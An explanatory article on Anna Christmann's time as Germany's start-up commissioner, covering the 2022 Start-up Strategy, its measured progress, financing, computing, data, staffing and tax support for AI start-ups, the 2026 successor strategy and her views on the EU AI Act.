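# Anna Christmann as Germany's start-up commissioner: the 2022 Start-up Strategy and support for AI start-ups

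## What was Christmann's job, and what did the Start-up Strategy set out to do?

Anna Christmann (born 1983) is a German politician of the Greens who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2017 to 2025. From January 2022 until the change of government in May 2025, she was also Start-up commissioner, formally the commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups at the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (BMWK, or Economy Ministry). Her minister was Robert Habeck, a fellow Green. The central document of her term is the Start-up Strategy, a federal plan of 127 measures for young companies. The cabinet adopted it on 27 July 2022. It covered start-ups in all fields, from farming technology to medicine, and its support for AI companies was spread across several parts of the plan.

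### The post

Habeck had just appointed Christmann the federal government's aerospace coordinator when, on 19 January 2022, news emerged that she would also become start-up commissioner. Deistler (2022), in *Bundestag*, relayed the news from the business magazine *Capital*; neither Christmann nor the ministry had yet confirmed it. Her predecessor, the Christian Democrat Thomas Jarzombek, had also held both posts. Before 2022 Christmann had been her parliamentary group's spokesperson on innovation and technology, and from 2018 to 2020 she sat on the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also appointed her to his advisory body on AI.

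In its organisation chart of March 2022, the BMWK listed Christmann as the federal government's coordinator for aerospace, but as commissioner for start-ups only within the ministry. She was also not part of the ministry's political leadership. Table.Media's *Beauftragte der Bundesregierung* (2025), a list of federal commissioners before and after the change of government, identifies Michael Kellner and Franziska Brantner, two Greens with comparable posts in the same ministry, as parliamentary state secretaries. Parliamentary state secretaries are a minister's deputies in dealings with parliament. The list identifies Christmann only as a member of the Bundestag.

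The job was mostly talking to people. A commissioner could consult founders and investors, bring officials from different ministries together and argue for start-ups in public. AHK Griechenland's *Thomas Jarzombek*, a profile of Christmann's predecessor from the German chamber of commerce in Greece, gives dialogue with stakeholders as the focus of the job.

Christmann described her start in office in similar terms in *Governing the future of aerospace, the maritime industry and tourism* (Cerny and Keim, 2022), an interview from two weeks before the strategy's adoption. She said she had used her first months "to get to know the players" and to start the first key projects. She was talking about aerospace, however, and the goals she named for the end of the term also concerned aerospace: sustainable aviation fuel, test flights of a hydrogen aircraft and a competitive European launcher industry.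 She divided her time between the start-up post, this aerospace work and a seat in parliament. In a short statement on digital policy in general, in the European Patent Office's *Anna Christmann*, she called continued digital innovation "imperative for Europe to maintain global competitiveness" and to meet its climate goals.

Christmann controlled neither funding nor legislation. The published strategy, BMWK's *Die Start-up-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2022), assigned each federal measure to the ministry responsible for the subject, which had to pay for it within its existing budget and financial plan. The strategy therefore had no budget of its own for a commissioner to direct.

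Employee shares are a good example. Start-ups often cannot pay competitive salaries and offer a stake in the company instead. The government promised to make this easier through tax rules in a planned Future Financing Act. The Finance and Justice ministries had agreed on the act's outline, but the other ministries concerned still had to agree. As the Economy Ministry's commissioner, Christmann could urge her ministry to push for a good result.

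### How the strategy came about

The ministry began with an online consultation, which drew about 80 written submissions. In March 2022 it held six workshops on financing, talent, employee shares, women founders, spin-offs from research, and data, to which it invited outside experts, the Chancellery and the other ministries. No workshop was devoted to AI. The ministry also stepped up its exchanges with the federal states, the Länder, which run the universities and much else that matters to founders. The process took about six months from Christmann's appointment to the cabinet's decision, which is quick for a document that every ministry had to accept. The BMWK presents the process as the ministry's work, so it is hard to say how much of the text came from her.

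An annex summarises the workshop participants' views, with a note that these are not necessarily the government's. In the session on financing, participants judged that the existing federal programmes worked well. Some saw a gap in funding for technology-heavy companies at the very start, and all agreed that the later, larger rounds were a problem. In the session on talent, they complained that German visa procedures were slow and complicated by international standards, and a few proposed a special "tech visa". The government promised to aim for a fast, digital visa process but did not include the tech visa in its measures. The strategy also draws on the written submissions. Its chapter on public contracts cites a figure from Bitkom, the digital industry's association, that only 31 percent of start-ups had tried to win one.

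The government wanted more start-ups and wanted the successful ones to stay in Germany. Venture capital, money invested for a share in companies too risky for bank loans, had reached a record of about €15 billion in 2021, and at the start of 2022 the country had 25 "unicorns", start-ups worth at least a billion dollars. But research was producing fewer companies than before. In western Germany, the number of knowledge-based companies founded each year per 10,000 working people had fallen from 6.9 to 4.2 over twenty years. Big financing rounds also depended on foreign investors.

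The Start-up Strategy set few firm targets. The government hoped that founders would one day be able to set up a company entirely online, if possible within 24 hours, and it welcomed the European Commission's goal of doubling the number of unicorns in Europe by 2030. The usual deadline was otherwise the end of the parliamentary term.

The measures fall into ten fields of action. The government marked some measures as priorities and later counted these double when it measured its own progress. The table uses the list of measures annexed to BMWK's *Zweiter Fortschrittsbericht zur Umsetzung der Start-up-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2024), the government's second progress report to the Bundestag. The last column gives the total with priority measures counted twice.

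| Field of action | Priority measures | Other measures | Weight in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Financing | 21 | 3 | 45 |
| 2. Talent and employee shares | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 3. Simpler, more digital company formation | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 4. Women founders and diversity | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| 5. Spin-offs from research | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| 6. Start-ups serving the common good | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 7. Public contracts | 9 | 0 | 18 |
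| 8. Access to data | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| 9. Regulatory sandboxes | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10. Start-ups at the centre (networks, hubs, advice) | 4 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 76 | 51 | 203 |

The Start-up Strategy mentions AI in several places but does not give it a field of its own. It lists AI among the technologies that the Future Fund, the government's €10 billion programme for start-up investment, should favour. AI also appears in the fields on data and regulatory sandboxes (supervised real-world tests under adapted legal conditions). The strategy also includes a plan for an AI centre within the German Accelerator, a programme that helps start-ups expand abroad.

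### Counting what got done

The government had promised to report every year, and it did so with a traffic-light system. Green means that a measure is complete or being implemented continuously, yellow means that there have been concrete, substantial preparations, and red means that there have been none so far. In September 2023 the federal government reported that more than 40 percent of the measures were green and half were yellow (Bundesregierung, 2023). A year later the BMWK put yellow at 17 percent, red at 2 percent and green at 81 percent, a gain of 36 percentage points, which implies that 45 percent were green in 2023.

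Many of the plan's measures were close to completion, but the number is a poor guide to progress in the field on sandboxes.

The field's one priority measure is a law to make sandboxes easier to set up. The other three measures commit the government to argue for start-up-friendly AI sandboxes in the negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence; to encourage towns and Länder to run their own sandboxes; and to expand a network and focus an existing prize more on start-ups. The law counts for two points and the others for one each, making five in total. The field's score rose from 20 percent, or one point, in 2023 to 40 percent, or two points, in September 2024. The sandbox law was then still a draft that had not reached the cabinet, so the two points almost certainly came from two of the smaller measures.

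The double weighting makes the missing law slightly more visible here. If every measure counted once, two out of four would give 50 percent. In the overall figure, however, the law accounts for only two of 203 points, or about one percentage point. The government could have dropped all four sandbox measures and still reported more than 97 percent.

The percentages also depend on how the ministry divided its promises into entries. The Future Financing Act appears in the financing field as four priority entries with a combined weight of eight, including one for shares with multiple voting rights and one for easier capital increases. The sandbox law was to bring common standards, new clauses permitting experiments, a check of future laws for such clauses and an advice centre, but it counts as one entry with a weight of two. Nothing suggests that the ministry divided its promises this way to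 flatter the result.

Many of the entries counted as measures are promises to examine something, inform people or argue for a position in Brussels. For example, the government made it a priority to examine how it could make remote work from abroad easier. On the scale used here, that examination counts as much as the sandbox law, and it can turn green without any change in the law that a founder would notice.

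In its notes on method, the BMWK concedes that the measures differ greatly in kind, political and practical importance, and the effort they take. It advises readers to consider the figures together with the written descriptions. That is sensible advice, but the headline figure circulated without it. Habeck opened his foreword to the second report with the 80 percent figure.

He also wrote that he was convinced the strategy was already bearing fruit, pointing to the number of new start-ups, which had risen by 15 percent in the first half of 2024 compared with the previous six months. The count of government actions doesn't support that link, because it doesn't measure their effects. Nor does the timing show that the strategy caused the rise. The number of new start-ups had fallen by 18 percent in 2022, to 2,619, and in the foreword to the first report the federal government had blamed an uncertain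 economic outlook for people's reluctance to start companies. If the economy explains the fall, it may well explain part of the recovery.

### The successor of 2026

Christmann's time in office ended when the Greens left government in May 2025. On 7 May the new government abolished the post of aerospace coordinator with immediate effect (Bundesregierung, 2025). The ministry lost responsibility for climate policy and is now the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy (BMWE).

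In July 2026 it sent the Bundestag a new plan, BMWE's *Startup- und Scaleup-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2026). A scale-up is a start-up that has found its market and now has to grow fast. The new plan is larger than the old one, with 152 measures in eight fields. The consultation behind it was also larger, with about 300 written submissions and ten workshops attended by some 200 people.

The arrangements for carrying out the measures are largely the same as in 2022. Each ministry remains responsible for its own measures and pays for them from its existing budget, and the government will again report every year. If anything, there are more caveats. All measures now expressly depend on available money and staff positions and on EU state aid rules, and the entry on INVEST, which gives grants to private investors in young companies, includes a note that its funding is not yet certain. The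 ministry also wants the ministries to meet regularly to review progress and spot new problems early. This is a tighter arrangement than the contact points for start-ups that the government planned in every ministry in 2022.

The emphasis has moved in two directions. The first is towards growth, as the BMWE argues that Germany still does not turn enough successful start-ups into large companies and keep them in the country. The government had a similar worry in 2022, when it feared that growing start-ups would have to leave for lack of finance. This suggests that the problem has eased little in four years, although the ministry counts the first strategy among the progress made. Germany is no longer short of new companies, with a record 3,053 start-ups founded in the first half of 2026.

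The other direction is defence. Security and defence companies now have their own field and equal access to the federal support programmes for start-ups. Judging by the headings, some concerns of Christmann's years have become less prominent. Women founders and diversity no longer have a separate field, and neither do start-ups serving the common good. Sandboxes now come under education, spin-offs and transfer, and access to data comes under public contracts and competition. AI still has no field of its own, but it is more visible than before, as the ministry lists AI sandboxes in health care and an "Agentic AI Hub" among its top measures.

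## How was growth capital supposed to reach AI start-ups?

The Start-up Strategy gave financing more weight than any other field. The government worried most about the late rounds, when a company that already has a product raises money to expand and usually needs far more than it earns. Investors from the United States and Asia dominated the largest rounds. In the strategy, the BMWK cited a study by Reiner Braun and colleagues, who found that US investors had supplied 63 percent of the financing of Europe's 20 largest growth companies.

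The government saw this as a risk to jobs, innovation and technological sovereignty, the ability to develop key technologies without depending on other countries. This was the cabinet's reasoning, not a personal statement by Christmann. The 63 percent figure describes the very top of the European market, so it doesn't show how hard it was for a typical German AI start-up to raise money.

### Three routes to a company

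The government relied mainly on the €10 billion Future Fund, which invests through KfW, the state development bank, until the end of 2030. It hoped private investors would add €20 billion, bringing the total to €30 billion.

AI comes first in the list of areas the money should favour, which also includes quantum technology, hydrogen, medicine, sustainable mobility, the bioeconomy, the circular economy, and climate, energy and environmental technology. The government still had to decide its priorities among these areas, and it reserved no share for AI. It did set a share for green and social companies in a separate programme with the European Investment Fund (EIF), an EU body that finances smaller companies. On average, at least 20 percent of that programme's new fund investments had to go to them.

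Most of the money goes through funds of funds. The EIF or KfW Capital, the venture capital arm of KfW, puts federal money into private venture capital funds, whose managers choose the companies. An AI start-up financed this way negotiates with a private investor and may hardly notice that public money is involved. Private investors can invest both in the fund and in the company's financing round. The government therefore has little say over which companies receive the money. KfW Capital can pick funds with a certain focus, but the examples the BMWK gave in 2022 were climate technology, social impact and diversity, not AI.

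The Growth Fund (Wachstumsfonds Deutschland) is the best example of how this was meant to work. It reached its €1 billion target at the end of 2023. About two thirds of the money came from private institutions such as pension funds and insurers, the ratio the government needed for the Future Fund as a whole. The BMWK reported that by September 2024 the Growth Fund had put more than €400 million into 24 German and European funds. Each received about €17 million on average to divide among its own companies.

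A public fund can also invest directly by buying shares in a start-up, usually alongside private investors. The DeepTech & Climate Fonds does this for companies that have demanding technology and will take a long time to become profitable. With this kind of investment, the state can decide to back an AI company.

The last route is venture debt, which means loans to young companies that an ordinary bank would turn away. Founders keep more of the company than if they sold shares to an investor, but the loan has to be paid back. Such loans are therefore more useful to a company with predictable income than to one still spending heavily on research.

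### The programmes and their age

An annex to the second progress report lists each programme's launch year and the federal money committed to the institutions that run it, mostly as of the end of 2023.

| Programme | Launch year | Route | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIF growth facility | 2021 | Private funds | 2,891 |
| KfW Capital growth facility | 2021 | Private funds | 2,491 |
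| DeepTech & Climate Fonds | 2021 | Direct stakes | 1,000 |
| Venture Tech Growth Financing 2.0 | 2022 | Loans | 1,155 |
| Growth Fund | 2022 | Private funds | 291 |
| European Tech Champions Initiative | 2023 | Very large European funds | 1,000 |
| RegioInnoGrowth | 2023 | Equity and junior loans through the Länder | 450 |
| Emerging Manager Facility | 2023 | Smaller funds with young, diverse teams | 200 |
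| HTGF Opportunity | 2024 | Direct stakes | 660 |

The total is slightly above €10 billion because some programmes also include money from the ERP special fund, an older federal fund. About €6.4 billion, or 63 percent, belongs to three programmes from 2021, before Christmann took up her post. The Start-up Strategy still lists all three among its priority measures. The DeepTech & Climate Fonds only began investing in February 2023, during her term, but the basic design and most of the money came from the previous government.

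### What had reached companies by 2024

After a commitment in the table is made, the institutions still have to commit the money to funds and companies, which draw it down over several years. By the end of 2023, the Future Fund had made investment commitments of €1.9 billion and paid out €475 million, less than 5 percent of the €10 billion.

The BMWK regards this as on schedule. Funds of this kind run for ten to fifteen years and pay in stages, often only when a company reaches an agreed milestone. The ministry argues that holding money back steadies the market when private investors withdraw. This argument has some merit, because private investment did fall sharply after 2021. But a payment planned for 2028 did not help an AI company that needed money in 2023. The government seems to have shared this concern, since it decided to bring forward up to €500 million of Future Fund money over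 the next two to three years.

The sums per company were also small. By September 2024, the DeepTech & Climate Fonds had invested about €43 million in ten companies, an average of €4.3 million each. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the French AI company Mistral announced a single round of €3 billion in September 2026. That is about 70 times what the German fund had invested in all ten of its companies.

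The comparison is a little unfair, because rounds have grown since 2024, the fund invests with partners, and it can add money later. Mistral also develops foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. These are exceptionally expensive to develop. Most AI start-ups build products on existing models and need much less money. They could find €4 million from a patient investor very useful, though it would hardly matter to a company trying to compete with OpenAI.

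HTGF Opportunity, which started in June 2024, comes closer to the later rounds. It can invest up to €50 million in a company in individual cases, but only in the most successful companies that the High-Tech Gründerfonds (HTGF), the federal government's early-stage investor, has already financed.

### More direct stakes and more private money

In February 2024 the government released €1.75 billion for young technology companies. Only €150 million of this was additional to the Future Fund. The other €1.6 billion came from a reserve within the fund's original €10 billion.

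The government planned to use it differently, putting up to €850 million into direct stakes in start-ups in fields such as AI, climate technology, quantum technology and biotechnology. It wanted KfW Capital to open this programme by the end of 2024. The programme was for large rounds, and for start-ups in which a fund backed by KfW Capital already held a stake. A private investor would therefore have examined each company first, which protects taxpayers but excludes companies that such funds have not invested in. The whole €850 million would have covered less than a third of Mistral's round.

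Public money alone would not be enough, and most of Germany's large pools of private capital belong to insurers and pension institutions, which invest cautiously. Early in 2024 the government therefore started the WIN initiative (short for "growth and innovation capital for Germany" in German) with financial companies and business associations. KfW coordinates it. The companies were to pledge investments, and in return the government would discuss better conditions: tax changes for funds, tax relief for investors who put their profits into new companies, share prospectuses entirely in English, faster approval of prospectuses by the financial regulator, and looser limits on risky investments by institutions. The government also commissioned a study on whether public funds, such as the one that pays for nuclear waste disposal, could invest more in venture capital.

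In its 2026 strategy, the BMWE aims to more than double the pledges, to €25 billion, so the current total must be below €12.5 billion. That is a lot for a market in which investors put about €7.2 billion into start-ups in 2025. But the money is for venture capital and start-ups of every kind, and a pledge does not mean that an AI company has received any money.

Some of the conditions did improve later. Investors who sell shares held as business assets can now defer tax on up to €2 million of profit, up from €500,000, if they reinvest it in new holdings. For insurers, the important change is in Solvency II, the EU's rules on how much of their own capital they must hold against their investments. If a venture capital investment qualifies as a long-term holding of shares, the requirement can fall from 49 to 22 percent of the amount invested. The German government had said in 2022 that it would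 use the negotiations on these rules to free up more institutional money. The revised directive appeared in January 2025, though many governments and the European institutions shaped it.

### Easier stock market listings

Venture capital investors earn their money when they sell their shares. If selling is difficult, they expect lower returns and invest less, so the government also wanted to make it easier for start-ups to list on the stock exchange.

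Besides setting tax rules for employee shares, the Future Financing Act lets companies issue shares with more than one vote each, so founders can keep control after a flotation. Under a simplified procedure, a company can issue new shares worth up to 20 percent of its capital, up from 10 percent, without first offering them to existing shareholders. An exchange can admit a company without a bank or similar firm as co-applicant. The act also introduced a German version of the listed shell company, which raises money first and then merges with a start-up to bring it to the market, and exempted the management of a wider range of investment funds from VAT.

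The EU's Listing Act lowered the minimum share of a listed company that the public must hold from 25 to 10 percent. This helps start-ups that want to go public without selling a quarter of the company.

None of this has changed the overall pattern yet. The BMWE, citing KfW research, reports that 92 percent of start-up exits are sales to another company and that flotations remain rare. This works against the aim of keeping companies in German hands, because the buyer may well be foreign.

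### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, which set out to build its own large language models, is the German AI company that best tests the approach. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, the founder's statement for a Bundestag hearing in May 2023, put the company's capital up to then at €28 million and the sum already allocated to OpenAI at about 20 billion, roughly 700 times as much. The whole Future Fund, over ten years and for every technology on its list, comes to about half of OpenAI's sum.

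An investment of €50 million, the most that HTGF Opportunity can make, would have almost tripled Aleph Alpha's capital, but OpenAI would still have had more than 250 times as much. Andrulis did not expect the state to close the gap. He wrote that partnerships between government and business could help European companies at certain points but could not counter the development alone. He also wanted large industrial companies and public authorities to use the technology, preferably from European suppliers, but a venture capital programme can't supply such customers.

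Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest language models in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, it had done so and parted with Andrulis before the Canadian AI company Cohere took an interest. Lack of capital is a plausible reason for the withdrawal, but one company's history can't show that more money would have prevented it.

In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere announced that they would combine. They present this as a merger, but a person familiar with the deal told the Canadian outlet BetaKit that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. They agreed terms in September. Soltys reports that the combined company will keep the name Cohere, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and use Heidelberg as a research centre. The deal still needed regulatory approval at the time and was expected to close before the end of the year. Aleph Alpha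 has meanwhile continued to produce models, including "Kolibri", a language model for public authorities and industry (dpa-AFX, *Aleph Alpha*, 2026).

The German money in the deal comes from the Schwarz Group, a retail company that was already a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha. The partners put its commitment at €500 million in structured financing (Schwarz Digits, *Sovereign AI for the World*, 2026), more than eleven times what the DeepTech & Climate Fonds had invested in its first ten companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the group also agreed to lead Cohere's next round. Cohere (2026) announced the first part of that round on 29 October. The target is C$7 billion, about €4.4 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, also lists Canada and the chipmaker Nvidia among the backers.

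This is a mixed result measured against the aims of 2022. A German investor is taking a leading part in a very large AI round, as the government wanted, and research stays in Heidelberg. But Germany's best-known developer of language models is becoming part of a company with a Canadian name and chief executive.

### The market since 2024 and the plan of 2026

Founding AI companies was not the main difficulty. The number of newly founded AI start-ups in Germany rose by 67 percent in 2023, before start-ups in general recovered. Investment has been slower to come back. Investors put about €3.6 billion of venture capital into German start-ups in the first half of 2024 and kept the same pace in 2025, when the total was €7.2 billion. That is about half the 2021 record and just under €90 per inhabitant, less than in the United States or Britain. These figures don't show how far investment would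 have fallen without the Future Fund. Despite the weaker investment, the number of unicorns grew from 31 in August 2024 to 36 in July 2026.

The new government will continue the Future Fund beyond 2030 and add money through the Deutschlandfonds, a broader federal investment programme, with a focus on deep tech, biotechnology and defence. It also plans to combine parts of the Future Fund to better serve AI and a few other strategic fields. It plans a second Growth Fund and a second European Tech Champions Initiative, which will be open to private investors.

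KfW Capital now invests directly in growing companies under the name Scale-up Direct, together with private investors from the funds it supports. The previous government had wanted to open a very similar programme by the end of 2024. The DeepTech & Climate Fonds is to become part of the High-Tech Gründerfonds, whose fifth fund should start in 2027 and serve as the federal government's main platform for direct stakes.

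The larger sums may come from pensions. Since a reform in early 2026, tax-supported private pension products have been able to include venture capital. The government also intends to add a funded element to the statutory pension system, as its pension commission proposed.

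## What did AI start-ups get in computing power, data and staff?

Besides money, an AI start-up needs computing power to train and run its models, data to train them on, and skilled staff. The Start-up Strategy had separate fields for data and staff, but not for computing power. Neither the strategy nor the second progress report quotes Christmann on any of the three, so the promises and claims in them are the government's rather than hers.

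### Computing power

The cabinet adopted the strategy four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the BMWK mentioned computing capacity in it only once, in one of the lesser measures on data. The government wanted public authorities and technology companies to develop and test AI applications together. It gave the example of "AI for Government", a programme of the GovTech Campus Deutschland, which provides the infrastructure and computing capacity for such projects. This could help a start-up working with a public authority, but not one that wanted to train a model for car makers.

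The more important change came in 2024, when the EU amended the regulation behind EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing initiative. EuroHPC can now buy and run supercomputers designed for AI, and start-ups get simpler access to them. A central European contact point is to help start-ups develop algorithms and test large models. According to the BMWK, the German government had pushed for better access for start-ups and supported the negotiations. It is hard to tell how much difference Germany's efforts made, since many governments took part.

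The supercomputers were probably the most useful offer of computing power to AI start-ups in Christmann's term. They were not among the measures in the 2022 strategy, so they don't count towards the government's own indicator of success, the 81 percent of measures that were green in 2024. The ministry reported on them as an extra.

EuroHPC has since chosen two German sites for its AI Factories: HammerHAI in Stuttgart in December 2024, and the JUPITER AI Factory in Jülich in March 2025. Start-ups can apply for computing time and get technical advice. This is most useful for training and testing a model. A company with paying customers also needs computers that answer requests day and night, and it usually still has to rent that capacity from a commercial cloud provider.

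There were still calls for computing power in 2026. By then, the government's expert commission on competition and artificial intelligence had finished its work. It recommended expanding AI infrastructure, improving competition and financing, cutting bureaucracy, and supporting start-ups and research spin-offs. In its July 2026 strategy, the BMWE said only that the government was examining how to carry out the recommendations and what to do next.

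None of the new strategy's top measures concerns computing power for start-ups. The infrastructure covered by the measures on "fair access to data and infrastructure" is broadband networks. The government will also examine whether technology start-ups need more shared facilities, such as clean rooms and prototype workshops, which are more useful to a chip company than to a developer of language models.

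The government wants the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law against abuses of power by large technology companies, to apply to big cloud services once the European Commission has designated them as "gatekeepers", companies that control access to a market. This is the most relevant measure for companies that rent their computing power. It could give start-ups fairer terms, but it would not add computing capacity. Other programmes may provide some of the missing capacity, since the ministry refers to the government's High-Tech Agenda for further measures that benefit start-ups.

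### Data

In a survey that the BMWK cited in 2022, only 38 percent of start-ups said they had enough access to data. At the ministry's workshop on data, participants complained that public registers were hard to analyse because they lacked common, machine-readable formats. They described Britain's company register, Companies House, as a better model. They also named legal uncertainty as one of the main obstacles to sharing data. Many companies had not yet thought of data as something they could sell.

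One of the government's own two main measures was a legal claim to open data from the federal government, free of charge and in machine-readable form wherever this was possible, sensible and lawful. With such a claim, a start-up could insist on getting the data rather than depend on the goodwill of each authority.

The government also wanted a Data Institute to advise start-ups and try out data trustees, neutral bodies that manage data on behalf of those who supply it. Some workshop participants wanted the institute to act as a trustee or a marketplace itself. Two years later, the institute did not yet exist. The BMWK reported two trial projects, on energy and on the long-term effects of Covid, and talks with bidders about the institute's tasks and organisation. The aim was to found a minimal first version by mid-2025, by which time Christmann had left office.

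The progress report's text does not mention the legal claim to open data or the AI vouchers, which belonged to the same field. The field's measures were worth 15 points in total, of which nine (60 percent) were green in September 2024. Two of the six missing points must belong to the unfinished Data Institute, and the field's three smaller measures could account for at most three of the other four. At least one more priority measure was therefore unfinished. New EU and German data laws had largely settled two of the candidates, which leaves the open-data claim, the vouchers and a plan for events to bring AI start-ups and smaller firms together. The government had taken no substantial steps on measures worth at least two of the 15 points.

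EU law brought more tangible progress. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people and companies the right to decide who gets the data from the connected devices they use. A factory owner could pass on a machine's data to a start-up that predicts breakdowns, even if the manufacturer would rather keep it. The government had promised in 2022 to argue for incentives to share data and for some compulsory access, though the law was the work of the EU institutions and all the member states.

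In 2026 the BMWE promised to make start-ups more aware of the new rights, which suggests that many had not heard of them. The ministry also pointed to a separate EU law, the Data Governance Act, which allows lower fees for start-ups and small firms.

The new government also plans a "data code" to reduce overregulation and bring the supervisory authorities' responsibilities together. Its reason is the growing complexity and legal uncertainty of data law, much the same complaint as at the workshop four years earlier. A Research Data Act is meant to make public data easier to use for research, including by start-ups, and to link data sets through a central trustee. The 2026 data measures mention neither the Data Institute nor a general legal claim to open data.

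### AI vouchers and support programmes

The AI vouchers were a promising idea. Small and medium-sized firms often hesitate to start an AI project because they can't tell whether it will pay off. Under the BMWK's plan, the government would cover a flat share of the costs if the firm worked with a start-up, which would reduce the firm's risk and bring the start-up a customer. The vouchers would have suited start-ups that build products on existing large language models, but a voucher for a small firm would not have covered the cost of developing one.

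The plan for a global AI centre at the German Accelerator seems to have gone better. The centre was meant to connect with AI centres in other countries. In 2024 the BMWK described it as already existing, and only one of the 20 smaller measures in its field was not yet marked green, so the ministry very likely counted the centre as done. The progress report gives no figures on how many AI companies the centre has helped.

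"AI Nation" was a later addition to the strategy. In September 2024 the government was examining whether to set up this nationwide AI initiative under EXIST, its programme for start-ups from universities and research institutes. The initiative was modelled on two incubators, K.I.E.Z. AI in Berlin and AI+Munich, which support early-stage founders. By July 2026, after a change of government, the BMWE listed AI Nation among EXIST's current pilot projects. Long-term funding is not certain, but the ministry wants to preserve the results when the funding period ends and to continue the project if the evaluation is positive.

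AI start-ups could also apply to programmes open to other applicants. One, the innovation programme for business models and pioneering solutions (IGP), supports ideas that need not be technical inventions. In the strategy, the government had promised to make the programme permanent, and most of the projects approved since then came from companies less than ten years old. The government planned a call for proposals on better uses of data and AI for late 2024. A programme for Germany's coal regions also supported AI projects, including the AI Village in Hürth, near Cologne.

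### Skilled workers from abroad

In 2022 Germany was short of 28,700 IT specialists, especially ones with university degrees. This was the largest gap recorded until then. The government responded mainly with a reform of immigration law, passed in 2023, that benefited employers in general.

Since June 2024, people from outside the EU have been able to apply for an "opportunity card", which lets them spend up to twelve months in Germany looking for a skilled job. They qualify by collecting points for qualifications, work experience, age and language skills. The BMWK expected start-ups to benefit in particular, because the card favours young people with potential. This may be true of junior developers, but an experienced machine-learning researcher will probably have a job offer before moving and would gain more from a quick visa.

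Participants in the 2022 workshop had complained most about visas. By September 2024, people could apply online at many German missions abroad for the EU Blue Card, a residence permit for highly qualified workers, and the government wanted to connect all missions by the end of the year. But an online form speeds up only the first step, because local authorities in Germany issue residence permits and other offices check foreign qualifications. The government was still working with the Länder and municipalities to make these steps faster and digital.

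Start-ups still faced a shortage of skilled staff in 2026. In figures that the BMWE cites, 37 percent of scale-ups call it a central obstacle to growth. About 32 percent of people working in German start-ups come from abroad, so slow immigration procedures hurt these companies directly. In response, the ministry plans a digital "Work-and-Stay Agency" to bring together the procedures for immigrant workers and students. Like its predecessor, the government will also examine how to make remote work easier, this time within the EU.

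### Employee shares

Start-ups that offer shares in place of higher salaries run into a tax problem, because the law treats free or discounted shares as pay. Without a special rule, employees owe income tax when they receive the shares. But start-up shares usually have no market and can typically be transferred only with the company's consent. Employees would have to use savings or salary to pay tax on shares they can't sell and that may turn out to be worthless.

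Germany already had a rule that let employees of smaller companies pay tax on their shares later. Most participants at the 2022 workshop thought the rule was a good basis, but they wanted to change when the deferred tax fell due. They agreed that the aim was not to make the shares tax-free. The Future Financing Act then extended the rule considerably. The table is based on the BMWK's account of the changes.

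| Condition | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Fewer than 250 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Yearly turnover, or alternatively balance-sheet total | Up to €50 million, or €43 million | Up to €100 million, or €86 million |
| When the company must have been within these limits | When it grants the shares, or in the year before | When it grants the shares, or in one of the six years before |
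| Maximum age of the company | 12 years | 20 years |
| Longest deferral | 12 years | 15 years, or until sale if the employer accepts liability for the tax |
| Employee changes jobs | Tax due at once | Tax can wait if the employer accepts liability |
| Yearly tax-free allowance | €1,440 | €2,000 |

Suppose an AI company that has had 300 employees for several years gives one of them shares worth €10,000, and that employee pays 42 percent tax on additional income, leaving aside surcharges and social contributions. Suppose also that the company makes its offer to everyone who has worked there for at least a year, since the allowance applies only if it does so under the Income Tax Act.

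Under the old rules, the company was too large for the deferral, so the employee had to pay tax immediately. After the €1,440 allowance, the employee owed about €3,595 in tax on the remaining €8,560. If the company later failed, the employee lost the money paid in tax.

Under the new rules, the employee owes no tax at first, provided that the company also meets the limits on age and on turnover or balance-sheet total. The employee will later owe €3,360 in tax on €8,000. If the company gives shares only to a few key researchers, the tax is still deferred, but the allowance does not apply and the later bill is €4,200.

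The higher allowance therefore saves this employee only about €235. The employee benefits much more from not having to find over €3,000 before selling any shares.

Most AI start-ups are far smaller than this one, and a young company with 40 employees could already use the old deferral. The important change for its staff is that the tax can now be deferred until the shares are sold, even if they leave the company first. Previously, an engineer who moved to another company after three years owed the tax immediately, even if the shares were impossible to sell. The longer deferral also helps, because the old twelve-year limit could expire before investors sold the company.

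However, the employer has to accept liability. If all 300 employees in the example received the same shares and paid the same tax rate, the company could be liable for about €1 million. A start-up with little cash may hesitate to accept that risk, especially for former employees.

Some companies had a further problem because their staff held shares in a parent company rather than in the firm that employed them. This is common in financial technology, where a regulated subsidiary may run the business. In September 2024 the government had a draft law to extend the deferral to shares in parent, sister and subsidiary companies if the whole group stayed within the size limits and none of its companies was more than 20 years old.

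Social contributions on employee shares are another open question. Participants in 2022 discussed a flat-rate payment modelled on Israel's system, but the changes the ministry reported in 2024 concern income tax. In the 2026 strategy, the BMWE makes employee shares one of its two top staffing measures and promises to adapt both tax and social security law.

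## How did Christmann think AI regulation and innovation fit together?

The AI Act covers every company that sells AI in the EU. Christmann thought that start-ups could cope with the law and even benefit from it, provided that politicians did not change it. She argued this in April 2025, about a month before she left office, in a keynote at the DMEA, a health technology fair in Berlin.

### The keynote

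Christmann noted that the EU now had common rules for AI, with national laws to follow, but that some people were already calling for the AI Act to be reconsidered, according to DMEA's *Why Europe should stick to its AI Act*, the fair's own account of the speech. Reopening it was "not my personal recommendation", she said. If that happened, "we will have legal uncertainty for everyone in the next few years". She wanted pragmatic implementation instead, so that companies knew what to expect. She said Europe could then set a standard with confidence, and trustworthy AI could become "a special mark of quality".

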